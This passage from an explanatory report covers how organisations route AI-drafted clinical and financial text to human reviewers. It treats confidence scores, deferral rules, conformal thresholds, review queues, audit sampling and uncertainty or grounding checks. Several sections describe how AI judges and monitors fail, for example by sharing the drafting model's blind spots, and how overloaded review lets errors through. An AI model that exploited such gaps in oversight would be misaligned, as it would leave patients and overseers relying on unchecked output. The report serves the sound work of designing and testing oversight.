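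The curve depends only on how the score ranks outputs. A common summary of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output gets a better score than a randomly chosen faulty one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for a coin toss. Calibration is a separate property, and a score can have either without the other. Take 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are faulty, and two scores that state each draft's chance of being correct:

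| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 99.9% | 90% |
| Faulty drafts | 99.7% | 90% |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Calibration | Very poor | Perfect |
| Drafts reviewed under the 0.4% rule | 0 | 1,000 |

Score A ranks every faulty draft below every sound one, but the cost rule sends reviewers only drafts that score below 99.6%. None of the 100 faulty drafts scores that low, so all of them go out unreviewed. Score B is correct on average but is the same for every draft, so reviewers have to read everything. Score A is much easier to repair. If the bank labels some drafts and raises the threshold to 99.8%, its reviewers see exactly the 100 faulty ones. With score B, changing the threshold can only switch between reviewing every draft and reviewing none.

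A language model's stated confidence can be almost the same whether it is right or wrong. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* reports on a model that predicted a dangerous complication of brain haemorrhage. Its mean stated confidence was 74.0 to 74.6 when it was right and 73.0 to 73.1 when it was wrong.

Good calibration on average can also hide large errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred models' implicit estimates of their own accuracy from how often they passed decisions to a person. For GPT-5-mini, the estimate averaged 80%, against a true accuracy of 78%. But it was up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some comments the model checked for toxicity. A bank that looked only at the average would have sent far too many loan decisions to its staff.

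The same experiments suggest that the model shouldn't choose the threshold either. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, some of the eight models tended to act on it at little more than 50% accuracy, while others preferred to ask a person even above 90%. When the researchers told one model, Qwen3.5-9B, that an error cost four times as much as asking, which implies a threshold of 75%, its share of correct choices rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning to the cost information raised it to 78.8%. Fine-tuning brought it to nearly 100%, but a line of ordinary code can compare the likely accuracy with the threshold without error.

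### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends only on how likely the model is to be wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, which also takes into account how likely the human is to be wrong. Suppose a model misjudges 5% of loan applications from both employees and the self-employed, while loan officers misjudge 8% of those from employees and 1% of those from the self-employed. Chow's rule treats the two groups alike, but a system that has learned to defer sends the officers only the applications from the self-employed.

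*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train the model and the deferral rule together from examples that include an expert's decisions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews later methods that choose among several experts. With these, a clinic could in principle send one draft to a nurse and another to a pharmacist. The training data is hard to get because a pipeline's log contains human decisions only for outputs that somebody reviewed, so the clinic would have to give reviewers some high-scoring drafts as well.

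CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a medical example from before hospitals used language models to draft text. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built it for software that looks for breast cancer or tuberculosis in X-ray images (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022). For each past case, CoDoC needs the software's confidence score, the clinicians' conclusion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate whether the software or the clinicians are more often right at each score, and smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores because positive cases are rare. It then sends a new image to clinicians if it estimates that they are more often right at that image's score. CoDoC doesn't need access to the software's internals, so a hospital could add it to a product it can't modify.

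The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two readers had examined each woman's images, with arbitration where needed. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% while finding as many cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it outperformed both clinicians and the software for three of five commercial products. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have achieved a significant gain.

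The same method would probably work less well on drafted text than these results suggest. In CoDoC, the clinicians read a deferred image without seeing the software's assessment, so their errors are fairly independent of its errors. The nurse, however, starts from the model's draft and may adopt its mistakes. The researchers also knew from biopsies which women had cancer, while the bank may never find out whether its narrative was true.

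### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An organisation can also skip estimating p and set the threshold directly from labelled outputs. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple method. The organisation picks a tolerable rate of harm, then finds the most lenient threshold that meets it on past outputs plus one imaginary output with the worst possible result. Suppose the clinic has labelled 500 replies and wants at most 2% of all replies to be both faulty and released. The threshold it chooses can let through at most nine faulty replies from the 500, because the imaginary fault brings the total to 10 in 501, just under 2%. A tenth faulty reply would make it 11 in 501, or about 2.2%.

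The method works for any score, however badly calibrated, but it requires that a stricter threshold never increases the harm. The share of all replies that are both faulty and released meets this requirement, but the error rate among released replies can rise if a stricter threshold removes mostly good ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of past outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of gut polyps, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 points, so many splits exceeded 10%. A clinic that calibrates only once could easily exceed the target too.

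Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a stronger guarantee for LLM judges. Their judges choose the better of two answers, and the aim is that the choices a judge is confident enough to make agree with the human majority at a set rate, such as 90%. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a calibration set, usually 500 pairs of answers for which people have already chosen the better one.
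2. Have the judge choose too, and compute its confidence in each choice.
3. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Count how often the judge disagrees with people above it, and compute an upper bound that the true disagreement rate will exceed with at most 10% probability.
4. Lower the threshold step by step while the bound stays within the target. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
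5. On new pairs, accept choices above the threshold. Pass the rest to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and abstain if the strongest judge isn't confident either.

The third step provides the safety margin. If the judge disagrees with people on five of 100 choices, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 9.1%, which passes a 10% limit. With six disagreements, the bound is about 10.3%, which fails.

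Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as successive judges:

| Material | Target agreement | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, a benchmark for judges | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

Coverage is the share of pairs on which some judge made a choice. The simpler methods did much worse. On the summaries, GPT-4 never reached 90% agreement when it judged every pair. Accepting only choices in which it was at least 90% confident met the target in 42.0% of splits. A threshold that just met the target on the calibration set, without the margin, met it in 47.5% of splits. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) repeats the comparison with a target of 85%. Trusting GPT-4's confidence missed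 that target in every split on two of four datasets.

One of these judges can also be better calibrated than another but worse at ranking its choices. Jung and colleagues had each model imitate several annotators and used the agreement among those imitated annotators as the model's confidence. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 was better calibrated than GPT-4, with an average calibration error of 0.058 against 0.095, but GPT-4 ranked its choices better, with an AUROC of 0.723 against 0.632.

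For a clinic or bank, 90% agreement is far below the 99.6% in the cost example. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent labelled cases to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%, even if the sample contains no errors. The same formula gives 748 cases for a rate below 0.4%. More cases are needed if the sample contains even one error or if cases resemble each other, as invoices from one supplier do.

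### Applications in medicine and finance

The most developed medical application is CARE, which Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested on summaries of clinical notes, radiology findings and other medical text. CARE sends the reviewer individual sentences instead of whole documents. It highlights statements in the summary that the source may not support, and passages in the source that the summary may have wrongly left out. The researchers set 15% limits on both the share of summaries with an unflagged false statement and the average share of important omissions that go unflagged.

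CARE stayed within both limits on average in all five collections of documents. It flagged 8–24% of the sentences in the summaries, whereas rejecting whole summaries under the same limit on false statements would have discarded 28–84% of them. Checking for omissions would take far more work. In the three collections with the longest sources, reviewers would have to look at 62–72% of the source sentences. A summary saves a clinician little work if she has to reread that much of the record. At least one important omission would still go unflagged in 56–94% of long documents.

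The research in finance is less directly about drafted text. *FinAbstain* (2026) presents a market-forecasting system that can look for more evidence, abstain, reduce the size of a position or refer the case to an analyst. A person must review the case if the evidence is contradictory enough, even when overall uncertainty is low. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports a method that kept errors within the chosen limit on eight sets of questions, including medical exams and financial reports. These questions have known answers, which a credit memo mostly lacks.

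### What breaks the guarantee

All of these guarantees assume that new outputs resemble the labelled ones, and a model update can suddenly make that false. Jung and colleagues tested a mild version of this change by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, while keeping the judges the same. The procedure still met its target in more than 90% of splits, although coverage at 85% agreement fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. If a vendor updates the judge, a confidence of 0.9 may no longer indicate the same reliability, and the old threshold has no justification until somebody labels new outputs.

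A change in the mix of cases causes the same problem more slowly. Suppose 1% of the clinic's released replies about appointments are faulty, and 10% of those about medicines. If medicines account for one reply in ten, the overall error rate is 1.9%, just within a 2% limit. If a flu season raises their share to three in ten, the overall rate rises to 3.7%, though neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Patients who ask about medicines face a 10% error rate in both cases, because the guarantee covers only the average. Bedi and colleagues found that CARE's thresholds were less reliable when applied to another type of document without recalibration. *FinAbstain* reports coverage month by month because market data from one period may not resemble data from the next.

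Wrong labels are the hardest problem to notice, because the threshold looks valid on the organisation's own data. CARE's labels came from GPT-5, and a smaller model from the same family computed the scores. When the researchers added labelling errors that matched the smaller model's mistakes, the share of summaries with an unflagged false statement rose to 27% in one collection, above the 15% limit. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. On one set of consultation notes, CARE left 6.7% of important omissions unflagged according to one clinician and 21.0% according to another.

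The easiest labels to collect are the decisions that reviewers already make, but these understate the error rate. If reviewers notice half of all faulty drafts, a logged error rate of 1% corresponds to a true rate of about 2%. The ibuprofen reply would be logged as correct if the nurse approved it from the same incomplete chart that the model used. Labels for setting a threshold therefore have to come from people who check more than the ordinary reviewer does, with the original records open and enough time to search them.

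## The arithmetic of reviewing at scale

An organisation with more drafts than its reviewers can read carefully must choose between a quick look at everything and a slower look at a selection. The better choice depends on three numbers: p, the share of drafts that are faulty; r, the score recall; and d, the detection rate. Review stops a faulty draft only if the score sends it to a reviewer and the reviewer notices the fault, which happens with probability r × d. The share of all drafts that go out with an error is therefore

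p × (1 − r × d).

### A quick look at everything or a slower look at some

Take an invented hospital group whose software writes 10,000 drafts a day, of which 2%, or 200, are faulty.

| | Review everything | Review a flagged 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Time per draft | 45 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Reviewer hours | 125 | 67 |
| Share of faulty drafts that reach a reviewer (r) | 100% | 80% |
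| Detection rate (d) | 33% | 60% |
| Faulty drafts corrected | 67 | 96 |
| Faulty drafts released | 133 | 104 |

Selective review releases fewer errors here in about half the time. In general, it releases fewer errors if r × d for the selected drafts is higher than d for a quick look at everything. With a score recall of 80%, reviewers have to catch more than 42% of the faults in the selected drafts. If the extra time made no difference and they still caught a third, selective review would release 147 errors, compared with 133 from reviewing everything.

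The result therefore depends on the assumed rise in d from 33% to 60%. Some evidence for such a rise comes from other fields. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling radiologists' reading speed raises the risk of missing something by 25%. If text worked the same way, slowing from 45 seconds to two minutes would raise the detection rate from 33% to about 51%, and selective review would release about 118 errors. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points to patent offices, where examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and weaker ones. Neither finding is about AI-written drafts, so the size of the rise remains a guess until somebody measures it on them.

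The hospital group could instead keep reviewing everything and hire more people. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of people reviewing AI drafts, assume that each further minute of review catches fewer errors than the last, because reviewers find the easy ones first. If every 45 seconds catches a third of the errors still left, hiring has these effects:

| Reviewer hours a day | Time per draft | Errors released | Errors removed by the last 125 hours |
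|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 45 seconds | 133 | 67 |
| 250 | 90 seconds | 89 | 44 |
| 375 | 135 seconds | 59 | 30 |
| 500 | 180 seconds | 40 | 20 |

Quadrupling the staff removes only 2.4 times as many errors. Even that figure overstates the benefit, because reviewers cannot find some errors, like the one in the ibuprofen reply, however long they read. Under selective review, adding reviewers also cannot catch the 40 faulty drafts a day that the score misses, because reviewers never see them.

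The quality of a model's confidence score can affect staffing more than the model's accuracy does. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Answers would go to a clinician if the system's stated confidence fell below a threshold. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right on its own and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. GPT-5.4 would therefore require 960 more reviews per 10,000 answers, even though it was slightly more accurate on its own.

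An organisation can plan this way only if it knows how often its reviewers catch errors. If this has not been measured, Chatrath and colleagues propose stating the lowest reviewer success rate that would still meet the target. In the hospital example, reviewers must catch at least half of the faulty drafts they see to keep released errors within the limit of 120 a day.

### Why most flagged drafts are sound

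Of the 2,000 drafts that the score flags, 160 are faulty, so 92% of what the reviewers read is fine. The score is a fairly good one, since it catches 80% of faulty drafts and wrongly flags only 19% of sound ones. But there are 49 sound drafts for every faulty one, and 19% of a very large group is still a large group. If f is the share of sound drafts that the score flags, the share of flags that are right is

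r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

This share falls as the drafting model improves. If the score and the threshold stay the same, the hospital group's figures change as follows:

| Faulty share of all drafts | Drafts flagged | Faulty drafts among them | Share of flags that are right | Review time per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 160 | 8% | 42 minutes |
| 0.5% | 1,908 | 40 | 2.1% | 2.7 hours |
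| 0.1% | 1,884 | 8 | 0.4% | 13 hours |

A model that makes 95% fewer errors reduces the reviewers' work by only 6%. The last column also assumes that reviewers still catch 60% of faults, which is optimistic because people tend to overlook faults they rarely see. Under the cost rule from the previous section, flags that are right 0.4% of the time are barely worth reading, so the group has good reason to reset the threshold whenever the model improves.

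Benchmarks can hide this problem because they often contain far more errors than real work does. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested software that looks for made-up references in scientific papers. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the false references but also flagged 41% of the genuine ones. Just over half of the benchmark's references were false, and about 71% of the model's flags were right. If only 2% of references were false, 4.0% of its flags would be right. With access to databases, the model caught 97% of false references but flagged 48% of genuine ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged just 5% of genuine references but caught fewer than half of the false ones. At the 2% rate, about 16% of its flags would be right.

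### When the queue fills up

Sixty-seven hours of review a day looks like a job for nine people, who have 72 hours between them in eight-hour shifts. In practice this is tight, because drafts arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. According to the standard formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, the average wait before a review starts is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time,

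where ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use and c² measures how much review times vary. If all reviews take equally long, c² is 0. For one nurse whose reviews average two minutes, with c² at 1, the formula gives these waits:

| Share of her time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 3.3 hours |

Drafts wait less time with a larger team because whoever is free can take the next one, but the team still falls behind if drafts arrive faster than it can review them. If one of the nine reviewers is ill, the other eight have 64 hours for 67 hours of work, and the backlog grows by 80 drafts a day.

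AI drafts can lengthen waits even if they reduce the average time per task. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes about an hour by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts later come back with an error that needs repair. The average falls to 51 minutes, while c², which measures how much task times vary, rises from 0.10 to 1.25 because a few tasks now take hours. If manual work would have kept the team busy half the time, the average wait rises from 33 to 42 minutes. The AI drafts shorten the wait only if manual work would fill more than about 76% of the team's time.

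Reviewers with a long queue can spend less time on each draft or open fewer of them. Bartolucci and Vivo show that both are rational, since every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. They compare two workloads that differ only in how common risky drafts are. When risky drafts are rarer, reviewers check any draft with at least a 10.6% chance of error, but when they are more common, the queue gets longer and the threshold rises to 32.9%, so reviewers skip some drafts they would otherwise have checked.

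Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study the same conflict for a threshold that software adjusts. The best threshold becomes more lenient as the backlog grows and stricter as the model becomes less reliable. A bad model update creates both pressures at once. Beyond a certain combination of volume and unreliability, no threshold can maintain the safety standard and also keep the queue from growing indefinitely. Wang and Rachev criticise earlier work on learning to defer for assigning a fixed penalty to each human decision. Some newer methods are more realistic. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many fraud cases each analyst receives, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) allows for a reviewer's accuracy declining with workload.

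Hurried review can also make a model appear to improve because, as Naito points out, an institution sees only the errors its reviewers detect. If haste cuts the hospital group's detection rate from 60% to 30%, the group will log 48 corrections a day instead of 96, while released errors rise from 104 to 152.

A review process also needs a rule for outputs that nobody reviews in time. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, a suspicious payment goes through if no analyst examines it before the hold expires. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats oversight as ineffective once the expected wait for review exceeds the time in which an action can be undone. Its remedies include adding staff, changing the escalation rule, and blocking the action by default. Blocking is not always safe, because a patient who asks about taking ibuprofen for a sore knee and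 gets no answer may take it anyway.

Hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem if volume keeps compounding. Naito calculates that at 30% growth a year, doubling review capacity absorbs 2.6 years of growth, and argues for limiting how much work enters review. The argument is theoretical, is not calibrated against real institutions, and concerns places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls its caseload. The clinic's message volume is probably closer to that case, since it depends largely on the number of patients. An insurer whose customers use chatbots to write claims and appeals is closer to the patent office.

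### What an audit sample can show

An audit sample can reveal errors that reviewers missed, but confirming that errors are rare takes a large sample. If auditors check n released outputs and find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because a sample contains no errors with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the true error rate, and that probability falls to 5% when n × q is about 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use this bound, called the "rule of three", to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had.

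This is why, as Lonkar calculated, it takes about 3,000 checks that find no errors to support an error rate below 0.1%. At two minutes each, these checks take 100 hours, 1.5 times as long as a full day of selective review. The hospital group could check 200 outputs a day for 15 days, provided that neither the model nor the mix of cases changes during that time.

The rule also assumes that auditors find every error in their sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero must be interpreted in light of how thoroughly researchers looked. If auditors detect only a share d of errors, the upper limit becomes 3/(n × d). Keeping the same limit then takes 5,000 checks instead of 3,000 if auditors catch 60% of errors, and 9,000 if they catch a third.

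When auditors do find errors, the organisation can divide the observed rate by d, as it would for errors in reviewers' logs. With a detection rate of 60%, thirty errors in 3,000 outputs (1%) point to a true rate of about 1.7%. This works if auditors never mark a sound output as faulty. If they sometimes do, the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to people as well as to LLM judges. Written for error rates, it is

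true rate = (observed rate − f) / (d − f),

where f is now the share of sound outputs that auditors wrongly mark. If f is just 0.5%, the same 30 findings point to a true rate of 0.8%, half the earlier estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that the result becomes unstable with a weak checker. The gap between d and f is then small, so a slight mistake in either changes the answer a great deal.

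No formula helps if a check never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The chatbot's automatic gate passed all 100 simulated conversations in one batch, but human readers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, so the notes had no effect.

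### Checks that miss the same errors

A second LLM judge can raise score recall, but the gain depends on how often both judges miss the same faulty drafts. If each judge misses 20% of faulty drafts and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same drafts, 20% still get past both.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task much like a grounding check. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.39, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical errors. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

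k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and at this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time instead of the 99.99% that independence predicts, so unanimity is a weak reason to release a draft unread.

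With the same correlation, two judges that each miss 20% of faulty drafts would together miss about 10%, and the hospital group would release 92 errors a day instead of 104. If the judges' false alarms overlap to the same degree, reviewers would read about 2,900 drafts instead of 2,000. This would take 98 hours instead of 67, so stopping the 12 additional errors would require 31 more hours of review.

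Buying the judge from another company only partly reduces the overlap between its errors and the drafting model's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but the judge may miss a larger share of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes how a judge from the drafting model's family can give high marks to medical text with errors that neither model detects.

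Human reviewers can share these blind spots. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best judges caught 25–37% of omissions planted in clinical notes, about the same share that physicians caught in another study when they reviewed without the source document. If the score flags 30 of 100 omissions and the reviewer catches 30% of those flagged, 91 still go out. An overall r of 80% and d of 60% can completely hide such a group of errors.

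Combining checks can still help when they miss some of the same errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million tests. Single versions failed 387 times on average, while majority votes among three versions failed 131 times, about two-thirds fewer. If the versions had failed independently, the votes would have failed less than once on average.

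The larger gains come from combining checks that work in different ways, though a difference in design doesn't guarantee them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with another kind of grading model and found that they made many of the same errors, so using one after the other gained little. Adding fixed rules to LLM judges helped much more in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which planted faults in records of clinical AI agents' actions. The rules caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%, about what independent checks would achieve. Planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones, but the ibuprofen reply shows why the combination can work. A second language model that reads the same incomplete medication list will probably approve the same advice, but a rule that holds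 back painkiller advice whenever a specialist's letter is newer than the list would stop it.

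## Scores from model uncertainty and from checking against records

Software can score a response without anyone judging the draft, either by measuring how uncertain the model was when it wrote the text or by comparing the text with the records it should be based on. Uncertainty scores don't require a source document, so they also work for general medical knowledge. Comparing text with records, called a grounding check, requires the right record but can catch a false statement that the model would repeat every time. Most grounding checks also use a language model, but only to decide whether a passage supports a statement.

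### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The simplest uncertainty score is the probability of the tokens the model produced. One probability is enough for a multiple-choice question, because the answer is a single letter. For longer text, software has to combine many probabilities, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. Asking the model to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 is even easier.

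Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared the two methods on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams, with the official answers as the reference. For all nine models, token probability predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.71–0.87 against 0.51–0.70 for stated confidence. Stated confidence hardly varied in some models. GPT-3.5 typically gave 100, and 91% of its wrong answers scored above the best threshold that the researchers could find. GPT-4o, the most accurate of these 2024 models, had the best scores:

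| GPT-4o at its best threshold | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Score recall | 74% | 87% |
| Coverage | about 62% | about 72% |
| Wrong answers among those released | 5% | 2% |

The token probability wrongly flagged 21% of GPT-4o's correct answers, so it performed much like the invented hospital group's score. But its best threshold rounds to 100%, and a more intuitive cut-off such as 90% would release more errors. Some providers also hide token probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models.

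Token probabilities are harder to interpret for drafted replies than for exam answers, because a reply has many correct wordings. A low probability may reflect a choice between "take" and "use" instead of doubt about the dose. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* tests a score based on perplexity, which rises as the average token probability falls, and reports an AUROC of only 0.67 for distinguishing physician-confirmed diagnoses from incorrect ones.

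### Agreement between repeated answers

Software can also ask a model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, made this work for free text by grouping answers according to meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups,

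H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c.

Suppose the clinic's software queries a model ten times about how much ibuprofen an adult may take per day without a prescription. The usual US limit is 1,200 mg, and the higher figures below are limits for prescribed use.

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 mg ("1.2 g", "three doses of 400 mg") | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
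| 2,400 mg | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 3,200 mg | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

With ten answers, H ranges from 0, if all mean the same, to ln 10, or 2.30, if all differ in meaning. An H of 0.90 therefore gives a confidence score of 1 − 0.90/2.30 = 0.61. Grouping answers by meaning matters because ten different wordings of "1,200 mg" have a semantic entropy of 0, but would have an entropy of 2.30 if the software compared only the words.

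Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on questions about trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and mathematics, with models such as Llama 2 and Mistral. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. For longer passages, they split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

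In medicine, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that semantic entropy was the strongest score overall for clinical questions, even with a very small model. Models trained on biomedical text had no consistent advantage. Semantic entropy seems less useful when the question itself is unclear, as patients' messages often are. Its AUROC was only 0.45–0.62 in *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which concerns that kind of uncertainty. The score may also work less well for some patients than for others. *Calibrated?* (2026), which derived models' confidence from ten sampled answers, reports that mentioning a patient's religion or sexual orientation distorted both that confidence and the accuracy of the models' answers to medical questions.

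The method takes a lot of computation for long documents. *Reverse Probing* (2026) adapts it to clinical summaries by having a model explain each sentence ten times, so an eight-sentence summary takes 80 extra generations.

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on 706 questions about medical images. Two OpenAI models answered each question 15 times, and the researchers discarded answers with high entropy. A trained medical student marked the answers, and senior radiologists settled the uncertain cases.

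| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Answers kept | 334 | 499 |
| Correct among those kept | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Share of wrong answers filtered out | 77% | 50% |

The 68.3% figure follows from the study's results for its two image collections, although the abstract gives 63.8%. GPT-4.1, the newer and slightly more accurate model, answered more consistently, so the filter caught a smaller share of its errors. GPT-4.1 did worst on the questions that matter most to a patient, those asking what abnormality an image showed, and answered 12.8% of them correctly. The filter kept 31 of those answers, of which only three were correct.

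### Errors that a model repeats

Repeated sampling exposes arbitrary errors, where the model might as easily have given another answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't expose errors that come from the training data or a faulty input. If all ten answers about ibuprofen had been 2,400 mg, H would be 0 and the confidence score would be perfect.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well uncertainty scores detect errors that a model repeats, using general-knowledge and science questions and four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called an error consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with AUROCs of 0.82–0.92, but consistent errors with only 0.36–0.54, about the same as guessing or worse. The low scores follow almost by definition,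 because a consistent error has no entropy while some correct answers vary a little. Token probabilities also did poorly on consistent errors, at 0.46–0.63, and this result is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definition.

How much this matters depends on how common such errors are. Farquhar and colleagues took the success of semantic entropy as a sign that arbitrary errors were a large share of all errors. Tan and colleagues found that arbitrary errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, while consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If that trend continues in current models, uncertainty scores will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. The radiology results suggest the same trend, although they compare only two models.

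Tan and colleagues had a second model process each answer and trained a small classifier on both models' internal activations. This raised the AUROC for consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when training and test questions came from the same collection. Larger second models from a different model family helped most. The method needs labelled answers and access to the models' internals, which rules out most commercial models. It worked because the models rarely repeated each other's errors. On questions where one model was consistently wrong, a larger one consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. Models share far more errors on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because there are fewer ways to be wrong.

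### UQLM and combined scores

CVS Health, a US pharmacy and health insurance company, publishes free software for computing such scores. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *UQLM*, describe four families of scorers, each of which rates a response from 0 to 1:

| Scorer | Basis of the score | Works with | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Agreement between several answers, including semantic entropy | Any chat model | Several more answers |
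| White-box | Token probabilities | Models that expose them | None for the simplest scores |
| LLM judge | Grades from one or more models | Any chat model | One grading per judge |
| Ensemble | Weighted average of the others | Depends on its parts | Depends on its parts |

An organisation can tune the weights of an ensemble if it has a set of prompts with ideal answers. Otherwise, the standard ensemble averages three scores: how often the model's repeated answers to a prompt match exactly, how rarely they contradict each other, and the model's own rating of its answer. All three come from one model, so an error the model repeats will score well on the first two and quite possibly on the third. A clinic would probably gain more from adding a grounding check than another measure of agreement.

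Bouchard and colleagues object that checks comparing an answer with its source text can pass answers that merely repeat the prompt's wording. This criticism is fair for checks that count shared words, but less so for checks that test each claim.

### Checking claims against a patient's record

A grounding check splits a draft into claims, retrieves evidence for each, and tests whether the evidence supports the claim. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024), an early medical version, turned claims such as "the patient took blood thinners within the past 12 hours" into database queries. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) uses logical rules to compare statements with record entries. Experts found 97 of 104 summaries in that study clinically consistent, but this result reflects the quality of the summaries more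 than the accuracy of the check. Both methods suit medication tables and laboratory values better than free-text notes.

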